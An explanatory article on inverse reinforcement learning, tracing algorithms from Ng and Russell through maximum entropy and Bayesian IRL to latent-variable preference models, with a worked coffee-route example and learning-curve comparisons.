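# Inverse reinforcement learning as a baseline for learning preferences from demonstrations, and when it needs more data

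## Demonstrations, rewards and prediction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that look for a reward function that makes sense of a person's recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions by how much the person wants them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, which were letting a machine learn a skill from a skilled performer and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

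Researchers can also use the preferences that IRL infers to try to predict what a person will do next. This makes IRL an obvious baseline, an established method run on the same task as a new one so that their results can be compared. The newer methods considered here summarise a person in a few hidden variables and predict from those. Under some conditions, IRL needs more demonstrations than these methods to predict equally well.

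### The walk to the desk

A person carries coffee from an office kitchen to a desk. The short route is 4 metres and crosses a carpet. The long route is 6 metres and crosses tiles, where a spill does no harm. Over many trips, the person takes the long route 9 times in 10.

The standard model for behaviour of this sort is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses it to compare IRL with its older counterpart in economics. A *state* is the situation in which the person acts, here standing in the kitchen with a full cup. An *action* is what the person does in that state. It could be a single step, but here it is the choice of a route. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. They are nearly trivial here, since a person who sets off over the tiles ends up at the desk.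 A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and this person's policy is to take the tiles with probability 0.9. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, so one observed trip is one demonstration.

The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Where choices have later consequences, the total reward over time matters, and researchers usually discount it. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The walk to the desk is too short for discounting to matter, so its reward is a plain sum of −*a* for every metre and a further −*b* if the route crosses carpet. The tiled route therefore has reward −6*a* and the carpeted one −4*a* − *b*.

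### Why infer a reward at all

For the coffee walk, one could ask the person what they want, or guess. This is harder when several aims conflict. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving. Most people can list what a good driver cares about, but hardly anyone can state how many seconds of delay an extra metre of clearance is worth.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also warn that a system optimising a hand-written reward may exploit it in ways its author never wanted. For example, a coffee robot whose reward accounts for distance but not carpets will cross the carpet on every trip if that route is shorter. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a hand-written reward as evidence about the reward its author intended, alongside demonstrations, corrections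 and even a person switching the robot off.

Data on behaviour is often plentiful, too. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, too many to write by hand. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

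*Behaviour cloning* leaves out the reward and learns a policy directly from demonstrations, using supervised learning to fit a function from states to actions. For the coffee walk, the clone is little more than a tally of nine trips over tiles and one over carpet, so it predicts tiles tomorrow with probability 0.9. The tally doesn't require an explanation of the person's choices, and it is hard to improve on if the only goal is to predict what this person will do in this kitchen.

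Inferring a reward lets a robot evaluate choices the expert never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must drive across a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A clone that has learned to turn right at one junction doesn't know what to do at a junction the expert never visited, but a robot that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can still score the streets there. Similarly, *a* and *b* assign a reward to any route in any office, provided that distance and carpet are what matter and that the data determine both numbers, which they may not.

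A *latent-variable preference model* also does without an explicit reward. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity inferred from what it helps to explain, such as how careful a person is with other people's property. The model trains on many people, infers a few such variables for a new person and uses them to predict that person's choices. Rawat and Rust mention an early related model, ToMnet, which learns across many agents and recovers no reward function. Although *a* and *b* are also latent, they express what a route is worth to someone, whereas the variables in a latent-variable preference model need only capture how a person compares with others.

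### From reward to choice

If *b* is larger than 2*a*, the tiles have the higher reward and a perfect optimiser always takes them, so a single trip over the carpet would refute the model. IRL therefore needs a *choice model* as well as a reward function. This is an assumption linking reward to action, and it must allow for the tenth trip.

The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For an option c with reward r(c), Jeon and colleagues write it in effect as

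P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person and the coefficient β expresses how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity it turns into a deterministic choice of the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains in a discussion that also urges researchers to look for alternatives.

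With two routes the formula shrinks to a logistic function. The tiles lead the carpet by (−6*a*) − (−4*a* − *b*) = *b* − 2*a*, so with β set to 1

P(tiles) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* − 2*a*))).

We can set β to 1 here without loss of generality, because doubling β while halving *a* and *b* leaves every probability unchanged. If someone takes the tiles 9 times in 10, the odds of taking them are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so *b* − 2*a* is about 2.2. If *a*, the penalty for walking a metre, is 1, then *b*, the penalty for crossing the carpet, is about 4.2.

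This formula is called the softmax in machine learning and the multinomial logit in economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it is the Bradley–Terry model when options are compared in pairs. The survey also connects it with Luce's axiom of choice, which implies that the odds of choosing tiles over carpet stay the same if a third corridor opens.

Researchers agree less about where the randomness comes from. In the economists' account, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Perhaps someone was mopping the tiles on the tenth trip. The IRL literature more often assumes that the person directly prefers to mix their actions. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a third assumption, that the person is content with choices that are, on average, within some margin of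 the best. All three accounts give the same probability for tomorrow's route, so choosing between them makes no difference to predictions in the same kitchen.

Other assumptions in the formula do matter. The sum in the denominator runs over the person's options, which nobody observes. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, and they acknowledge that an analyst who gets that set wrong may also get the reward wrong. For example, someone who has never noticed the tiled corridor doesn't show, by not taking it, that they place little value on carpets. The formula also keeps *a* and *b* constant from one trip to the next. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews research on uncertain or error-prone people, and even that research assumes the person's policy is fixed over time, as does the coffee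 example.

### Scoring a forecast

A flexible enough model can perfectly fit the trips used to estimate *a* and *b* and still forecast badly. So the analyst sets some trips aside and compares the model's forecasts with what the person did on these *held-out* trips. The simplest measure of *prediction accuracy* is the share of held-out actions that the model predicts correctly. Rawat and Rust cite an early application of IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the held-out paths.

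Whether 80 per cent is good depends on what a simpler method would have scored. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of how 28 learning algorithms improve with data, includes a dummy model that always predicts the most common answer. On the coffee walk, the dummy predicts tiles every time and is right on 90 per cent of trips. If the trips are independent, no model has a higher expected accuracy, however much it captures about the person.

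Accuracy doesn't measure how close a model's probabilities are to the person's behaviour. Suppose a person takes the tiles on 90 per cent of trips, and one model gives the tiles a probability of 0.9 while another gives them 0.6. Both models predict tiles and score 90 per cent, but only the first matches how often the person takes them. The *log-likelihood* distinguishes the two models. It is the sum, over the held-out trips, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Per trip, the first model averages 0.9·ln 0.9 + 0.1·ln 0.1, which is about −0.33, and the second averages −0.55. A coin toss would average −0.69. The log-likelihood also penalises overconfidence. A model that gives the tiles 0.99 averages −0.47, because it gives the occasional carpet trip a probability of only 0.01. The *log-loss* is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower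 is better.

### What "needs more data" means

A *learning curve* plots performance on new cases against the number of training cases. Performance can vary with which trips are in the training set, so Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, define the curve as the expected performance over random training sets of each size. In practice, researchers approximate it as Yan and colleagues do, by training repeatedly on different splits of the data and averaging the held-out scores.

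Two simple learners that only count trips and start from even odds are enough to draw such curves for the coffee walk. The quick counter starts as if it had already recorded one trip each way, and the slow counter as if it had recorded five each way, so new evidence moves the slow counter less. For a person who takes the tiles 9 times in 10, their expected log-loss on a new trip is as follows.

| Trips observed | Quick counter | Slow counter |
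|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.445 |
| 20 | 0.345 | 0.388 |
| 40 | 0.336 | 0.353 |

Both columns fall towards 0.325, the lowest average loss that any forecaster can reach with this person. The difference between the two losses in a row is the vertical gap between the curves. After 5 trips, the slow counter's loss is higher by about 0.13. A claim that one method needs more data than another is about the horizontal gap, which compares how many trips each needs to reach the same loss. The quick counter reaches a loss of 0.39 after 5 trips and the slow counter after 20, so the slow one needs four times as many.

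Those two numbers, 5 and 20, are the *sample complexities* of the two learners at that level: the number of demonstrations each needs to reach a stated accuracy. (Learning theorists often use a stricter notion, which asks a method to come close to the best possible result with high probability, and not just on average.)

Sample complexity can depend on the error level, the task and the person. If this person had taken the tiles only half the time, the slow counter would have done better, because its starting guess would have been correct. Loog and Viering point out that the learning curves of two methods can cross, in which case the method that needs fewer examples to become passable needs more to become good. Across a large collection of classification tasks on tabular data, Yan and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of learning curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the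 error rose with more data or the gains did not diminish in the usual way. A curve that falls below the chosen error level and then rises above it again has no single sample complexity at that level.

For the coffee walker, IRL has to estimate two numbers, *a* and *b*. Ten trips, nine of them over the tiles, suggest that *b* − 2*a* is near 2.2 but don't determine *a*. A latent-variable model trained on other people in the office only has to identify the kind of person, such as someone who looks after carpets or someone in a hurry. Both methods are tested on predicting tomorrow's route, which depends only on *b* − 2*a*. Why, then, might IRL need more observed trips than the latent-variable model?

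## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward

What an IRL algorithm learns from ten trips to the desk depends on how it links reward to action. Most of the algorithms nonetheless share a loop, which Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, outlines roughly like this:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Solve for the behaviour that this reward implies.
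3. Compare that behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward to bring the two closer, then return to step 2.

Step 2 is ordinary planning, which computes a policy from a reward. On the coffee walk, this takes one line of arithmetic. In a city, the algorithm has to work out how someone with the guessed preferences would drive to each destination, and redo this after every adjustment. Algorithms differ in the choice model they use in step 2 and in what they compare in step 3.

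### Making the observed policy optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour that is already optimal. In the simplest case there are finitely many states, each state has its own reward, and the analyst knows the person's whole policy. Call whatever the person does in each state action 1, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under it. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows. The values therefore satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field from 2018, gives Ng and Russell's theorem in this notation. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action x,

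(P₁ − Pₓ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Everything to the right of the first bracket is V, so the condition is that action 1 leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Each inequality is linear in the rewards, and a standard linear programme can find rewards that satisfy all of them. For a coffee carrier who always takes the tiles there is just one inequality, −6*a* ≥ −4*a* − *b*, or *b* ≥ 2*a*.

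A reward of zero everywhere also passes the test, because it makes every policy optimal (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell therefore added two criteria for choosing among the candidates. They maximised the gap in value between the person's action and the next best one, summed over states, and subtracted a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A cap on each reward keeps the gap finite.

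For the coffee weights with a cap of 1, these criteria select the *a* and *b* that maximise *b* − 2*a* − λ(|*a*| + |*b*|). For any λ between 1 and 2, the solution is *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, which describes a person who likes walking and is indifferent to carpet. This is a simple explanation for always taking the longer route over the tiles, but it is probably wrong.

The tenth trip, over the carpet, fits the constraints only if *b* = 2*a*. That makes the person indifferent between the routes, so the reward gives no basis for a forecast of nine in ten. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell highlighted imperfect behaviour as an important problem for later work.

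The inequalities also require the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio prove that when the analyst estimates these from data, a variant of the method succeeds with on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples, where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and β is the margin by which the person's policy outperforms the alternatives. If no reward makes the policy strictly better than every alternative, β is zero and no finite number of samples is enough. The samples are used only to estimate the transition probabilities. The method takes the person's policy as given, so the formula doesn't include the demonstrations needed to learn it.

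The analyst usually has recorded trips, not a policy. Ng and Russell's algorithm for this case is the earliest form of the four-step loop. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of a state, such as whether it has carpet. It estimates how much reward the demonstrations and each candidate policy earn. A linear programme then picks the weights that put the demonstrations furthest ahead of the candidates. The algorithm solves for the best policy under those weights, adds it to the candidates and repeats.

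### Matching feature totals

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but gave up on finding the person's true reward. Their algorithm looks for a policy that would earn about as much as the person does, whatever the true weights are. They define the *feature expectations* of a policy π as the discounted feature totals that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. If the reward in each state is w·φ(s), the expected total reward of the policy is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same under every set of weights. Near misses are safe too. If the two vectors lie within a distance ε of each other, the totals differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to 1 or less.

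For the coffee walk, the features are metres and carpet crossings, and the person's average totals are 5.8 and 0.1. Abbeel and Ng's simpler variant, the projection method, can start from any policy, such as always crossing the carpet, which has totals of 4 and 1. It subtracts these from the person's totals and uses the result, (1.8, −0.9), as its first guess at the reward weights. The best policy for those weights is to always take the tiles, which has totals of 6 and 0. The person's totals lie nine-tenths of the way along the straight line from the first policy's totals to the second's, so the algorithm can stop. It outputs a mixture of the two policies that chooses one at random before each trip, taking the tiles with probability 0.9.

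That forecast is correct, although the reward behind it gives the person 1.8 for every metre. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that their guarantee depends only on matching the features.

They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, each between 0 and 1, the learned policy earns within ε of the person's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

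m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The proof bounds the error in the average of each feature, then sums over features. The result does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the person's policy. The maximum total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of that maximum. For a loss of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 1,750 demonstrations with 2 features, 19,000 with 15 and 100,000 with 64.

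Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less data than the bound requires. One used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, and their algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The conditions suited IRL, since the expert was optimal and the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the algorithm imitated five driving styles from two minutes of driving each. In one style, both the human driver and the learned policy spent 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane, though the experimenters had picked that policy by inspection from those the algorithm produced. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show how much data IRL needs on a typical task.

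The guarantee also concerns the reward earned, not the accuracy of predictions. Suppose the office has a third route, 5 metres long, that crosses half the width of the carpet and counts as half a crossing. Someone who takes the tiles on 90 per cent of trips and the full carpet on 10 per cent averages 5.8 metres and 0.1 crossings. So does someone who takes the tiles on 80 per cent of trips and the new route on 20 per cent. Feature matching treats these two people as equivalent, even though they choose each route with different probabilities.

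### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing, among all the distributions over routes that match the feature totals, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and any less even choice would favour some routes for reasons that the totals don't support. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has the form

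P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along route ζ, θ is the list of reward weights and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over every possible route. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole routes with β set to 1.

With three routes, the formula gives the tiled route a probability of about 83 per cent, the half-carpet route 15 per cent and the full-carpet route 3 per cent. The half-carpet route gets this probability even if the person has never taken it, because its length and amount of carpet are midway between those of the other two routes, and so its reward is too.

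Matching the totals this way is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. An algorithm can therefore find the weights by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. The gradient for each weight is the observed feature total minus the total expected under the current model. If the person walks further than the average distance under the model, the algorithm increases the weight on metres.

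The two-route coffee walk illustrates one iteration of the loop. The weight on metres is −*a* and the weight on crossings is −*b*. Both start at 0, so each route has a probability of 0.5 and the model's averages are 5 metres and 0.5 crossings. The person's averages are 5.8 metres and 0.1 crossings. The differences are +0.8 and −0.4, and a step of size 1 adds them to the weights, which gives *a* = −0.8 and *b* = 0.4. The tile route's reward is now higher than the carpet route's by *b* − 2*a* = 2.0, so the model gives the tile route a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2.0)), or about 0.88.

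| Steps taken | *a* | *b* | Average metres | Average crossings | P(tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 5.76 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.84 | 0.42 | 5.78 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| In the limit | −0.88 | 0.44 | 5.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

After one step, the forecast is nearly right, but *a*, the penalty for walking a metre, is negative, so the inferred reward implies that the person enjoys longer walks. Taking more steps or observing more trips with the same average doesn't correct this. The tiled route is always two metres longer and has one carpet fewer, so each step changes *a* by twice as much as *b* and in the opposite direction. The final values therefore depend on the starting values. From *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the procedure ends near *a* = 0.52 and *b* = 3.24, and also predicts the tiled route with probability 0.9.

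Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used a road network of more than 300,000 segments and 22 features, such as road type and the number of left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
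|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The figure of nearly 80 per cent that Rawat and Rust cite is thus a share of distance, not of whole paths. The fastest-route model, which learns nothing from the drivers, comes within seven percentage points of it. Maximum margin planning, a method in the tradition of Ng and Russell, looks for a reward that scores the demonstrated route clearly above all others, and Ziebart and colleagues note that it works poorly when no reward does so. These models use a single set of weights for all 25 drivers. The experiment shows that IRL can predict routes on a real network, but it doesn't show how many trips the method would need to learn one driver's preferences.

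### Choices made before the outcome is known

The 2008 formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that weights each path by the probability of its chance events. This can wrongly attribute lucky outcomes to the demonstrator's preferences.

A shortcut might have a door that is locked half the time. Compared with the tiles, the shortcut is worth +2 if the door is open and −2 if it is locked, and the person only finds out on arrival. On average, the two routes are equally good. The 2008 approximation averages the exponentials, giving ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76 for the shortcut and e⁰ = 1 for the tiles. The model therefore predicts that the person will take the shortcut with probability 0.79, as though they could choose whether the door was open.

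Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix this by letting each choice depend only on what the person has seen by then. Their solution works backwards from the end of the trip through three equations:

Q(s, x) = r(s, x) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, x))

P(x | s) = exp(Q(s, x) − V(s)).

Here Q(s, x) is the value of taking action x in state s, E averages over the next state s′, and the sum runs over the actions available to the person. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum turns the first two equations into value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. Because the equations now average the reward over chance outcomes, the shortcut and the tiles each get a probability of 0.5.

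The 2010 paper also proves that if a forecaster knows only the transition dynamics and the person's true feature totals, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any forecast. This is a good reason to use the method as a baseline when forecasts are scored by log-loss. But ten trips give only an estimate of the feature totals, and Ziebart and colleagues suggest penalising large weights to allow for the error. The 2008 paper adds that the error bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, so having many features is less of a problem here than Abbeel and Ng's bound might suggest.

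The advantage of maximum causal entropy over constraints that require optimality is clearest when demonstrations are noisy. In a helicopter simulator, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five flights of 100 time steps from a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning, trained on these flights, produced a controller that performed poorly under the true cost, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the cost inferred by maximum causal entropy performed better than the demonstrations.

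### A probability for every reward

All the algorithms so far return a single set of weights or a single policy, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2007, treat the reward as an unknown quantity with a prior distribution and update it with every observed action. Their choice model is the Boltzmann formula applied to single actions:

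P(x | s, R) ∝ exp(β·Q*(s, x, R)),

where Q* is the total reward from taking x now and acting optimally ever after. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the observed actions under it.

For example, suppose the coffee carrier is equally likely to be careful or hurried. Careful people have *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2 and take the tiles with probability 0.9. Hurried people have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and take them with probability 0.12. After one trip over the tiles, the probability that this person is careful is 0.88, and after two it is 0.98. The probability rises quickly because the prior allows only these two rewards. A vague prior over *a* and *b* would still be spread over many combinations after the same two trips.

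Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst knows nothing about the reward, and a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, when most states probably have negligible reward. Ng and Russell's algorithm, the earliest method, returns the single most probable reward under the Laplace prior if the person's policy is optimal and the analyst knows all of it.

Calculating the posterior directly is infeasible with more than a handful of states, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, proposes a small change to the current reward and updates the current policy if it is no longer optimal under the new reward. It then accepts or rejects the change based on the posterior probabilities of the new and old rewards. The average of many samples approximates the average reward under the posterior.

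On randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's method did, and its policies lost less value. The demonstrators were imperfect. They were either learners that stopped short of the optimal policy or planners that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. This somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, since Ng and Russell's assumes perfect behaviour.

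In road networks, the choice model can give equally good routes different probabilities, because it applies at each junction and not to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who chooses at random at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each a third. The junction-by-junction row in the taxi results uses this choice model without the Bayesian sampler. Its average log-probability for a test route was −7.91, against −6.85 for maximum entropy, so maximum entropy gave the real route nearly three times the probability in a typical case.

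### What each step costs

The observed half of step 3 takes little computation, because the algorithm adds up features over the recorded trips only once and needs no model of the environment. Step 4 also takes little computation when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It is a subtraction in the maximum entropy method and a small optimisation problem in Abbeel and Ng's method.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation, and so does the other half of step 3, working out which features the implied behaviour would accumulate. Listing every route quickly becomes impossible, since twenty junctions in a row with two exits each give over a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues instead use a backward pass to compute the probability of each action in each state, and a forward pass to compute how often the person would visit each state. The work grows with the number of actions and the length of the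 trip, not with the number of routes. Their 2008 algorithm is approximate because it cuts off long trips at a fixed horizon. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an exact version improves on it.

Both passes require the transition dynamics. For the coffee walk these amount to a floor plan, and for the taxis a road map, but no similarly simple description exists for a robot arm or a crowded pavement. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list among Abbeel and Ng's assumptions that the analyst knows the dynamics well enough to solve the problem once the reward is given. Without a model, an algorithm can estimate a policy's reward by trying the policy many times, which requires a simulator or access to the real environment. Behaviour cloning needs neither. Abbeel and Ng's count of demonstrations excludes the data needed to learn the dynamics,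 though that data need not come from the person whose preferences are in question.

Step 2 takes the most computation in the Bayesian method, because each new sample is a new reward for which the planning problem must be solved again. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the basic version may have to solve it thousands of times.

A neural network can represent rewards that no weighted sum of hand-picked features can, but when the states are images or robot joint positions, there are too many to run the backward pass over every one. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) traces the methods that followed. One group estimates Z from a sample of trajectories instead of computing it in full. Guided Cost Learning, from 2016, samples trajectories from the policy it is training and alternates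 a few reward updates with a few policy updates, so it never solves step 2 completely.

*Adversarial* methods build on the same alternation. A classifier learns to distinguish the person's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as the person's. The classifier takes over step 3, and its output is the reward in step 2. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, the best-known example, produces a policy. Once the policy matches the person, an ideal classifier cannot separate the two, so its output no longer provides useful information about what the person wants. Later variants restrict the form of the classifier so that a reusable reward remains.

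*Inverse-Q* methods remove the inner loop. They train a network to represent Q directly, which gives a policy through the softmax, and then obtain the reward by rearranging the first of the three equations above, r(s, x) = Q(s, x) − E[V(s′)], with a discount factor on the second term if there is discounting. Zeng, Li and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Finite-time Guarantees*, object that such methods emphasise the policy at the expense of the reward. That matters little for forecasts in the same environment, which need only the policy. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, reduce maximum entropy IRL to standard supervised learning, using a classifier to predict actions and regressions to extract the reward.

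All of this reduces computing time, but not necessarily the number of demonstrations needed. Even if a method solves step 2 in a second, it still has to infer the reward from the same ten coffee trips.

### From the reward back to behaviour

To predict what the person will do, the analyst holds the reward fixed and runs step 2 again for the situation of interest. Using one choice model to fit the reward and another to predict can produce poor predictions even when the fit is good. If the analyst fits *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2 with the Boltzmann model but predicts with a perfect optimiser, the forecast gives the carpet a probability of zero, and a single carpet trip makes the log-loss infinite.

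How to use a Bayesian posterior over rewards depends on the task. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot built to maximize the person's reward should plan for the average reward. To predict what the person will do, the robot should instead compute a forecast under each possible reward and average the forecasts. After one trip over the tiles, when the person is careful with probability 0.88, the averaged forecast for the tiles is 0.81. The average reward has *b* = 3.7, and putting that into the Boltzmann formula gives 0.85, which is too confident given a single trip.

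The same procedure also forecasts behaviour in places where the person has never been. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this use of IRL and warn that rewards which explain the same demonstrations may lead to different behaviour in a new setting. For example, two rewards that forecast behaviour in the original kitchen equally well give different forecasts for an office where a 4-metre route and a 6-metre route are both tiled. The reward with *a* = 1 gives the longer route a probability of 0.12, while the reward that the maximum entropy steps reached, with *a* = −0.88, gives it 0.85.

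A learned reward can even help to predict where someone is going. Ziebart and colleagues take a taxi that has driven part of the way from A and is now at B, and give each possible destination D the probability

P(D | route so far) ∝ P(D) · Σ exp(reward of a route from B to D) / Σ exp(reward of a route from A to D),

where the sums run over all such routes and P(D) is how often drivers go to D in general. The ratio is small if the drive so far has been a poor way of getting to D. In their example with five destinations, a taxi heading west has taken a very inefficient route to any of the three in the east, so nearly all the probability falls on the other two. How it divides between those depends mainly on how popular each one is. The destination is a latent variable, which the model infers from the same few turns that it uses to predict the rest of the route.

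## How latent-variable models predict a person's choices

The taxi's destination is a latent variable that describes one trip. A latent-variable preference model makes the same kind of inference about a variable that describes a person and stays the same across trips.

Suppose that records of many coffee carriers show two types of people, equally common. Careful people take the tiles on 90 per cent of trips and hurried people on 10 per cent. A newcomer makes two trips, both over the tiles. A careful person would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a hurried person with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so by Bayes' rule

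P(careful | two tiled trips) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988.

The forecast for the next trip averages the two types' habits, weighted by these probabilities. That gives 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

Bayesian IRL with two candidate rewards used almost the same arithmetic, but it derived the tile rates from penalties for distance and carpet. The latent-variable model takes the rates from what other people did, and its calculation doesn't use distance or carpet.

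Knowing the two types greatly reduces the number of trips needed to predict a person's choices. The table shows the expected log-loss for a careful newcomer alongside that of the quick counter from the first section, which uses no data on other people.

| Trips observed | Two-type model | Quick counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.387 |
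| 10 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The quick counter needs between 20 and 40 trips to reach the loss that the two-type model reaches after 5. The two-type model has this advantage only because someone recorded enough other people to find the types, and because the newcomer belongs to one of them.

### Prior, encoder and decoder

Let D be the record of what a person did, with actions x₁ to xₙ in situations s₁ to sₙ, and let z be the hidden variable. The *prior* p(z) is how common each value of z is among people in general. The *decoder* p(x | s, z) gives the probability that someone with hidden variable z takes action x in situation s. The *encoder* q(z | D) takes a person's record and returns a probability for each value of z. In the coffee example, z is the type, the prior is half and half, the decoder is the pair of tile rates, and the encoder is Bayes' rule.

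The exact answer that an encoder should return is the posterior,

p(z | D) = p(z) · p(D | z) / p(D).

Here p(D | z) is the product of the decoder's probabilities for the n actions, and p(D) is the sum of p(z) · p(D | z) over every value of z, which has two terms when there are two types. In the models described below, z is usually a list of two to about a thousand real numbers and the decoder is a neural network, so the sum becomes an integral with no closed-form solution. The encoder in these models is also a neural network, and it approximates the posterior, typically by returning a mean and a variance for each number in z.

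To predict a new choice, the analyst averages the decoder's probabilities over the encoder's distribution, or over a few values of z drawn from it. For a new person, this takes one pass through each network. IRL, by contrast, must solve a planning problem every time it adjusts the reward.

### The training objective

Training should find an encoder and a decoder that make the recorded behaviour of many people probable. The natural target is ln p(D), summed over people, but p(D) is exactly the quantity that has no formula. The way round this is to multiply and divide by the encoder's distribution:

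ln p(D) = ln Σ q(z | D) · [p(z) · p(D | z) / q(z | D)].

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average, with q supplying the weights. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Swapping the two therefore gives a lower bound, which splits into two terms:

ln p(D) ≥ E[ln p(D | z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over values of z drawn from the encoder. This is the *evidence lower bound*, "evidence" being the statistician's name for p(D). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

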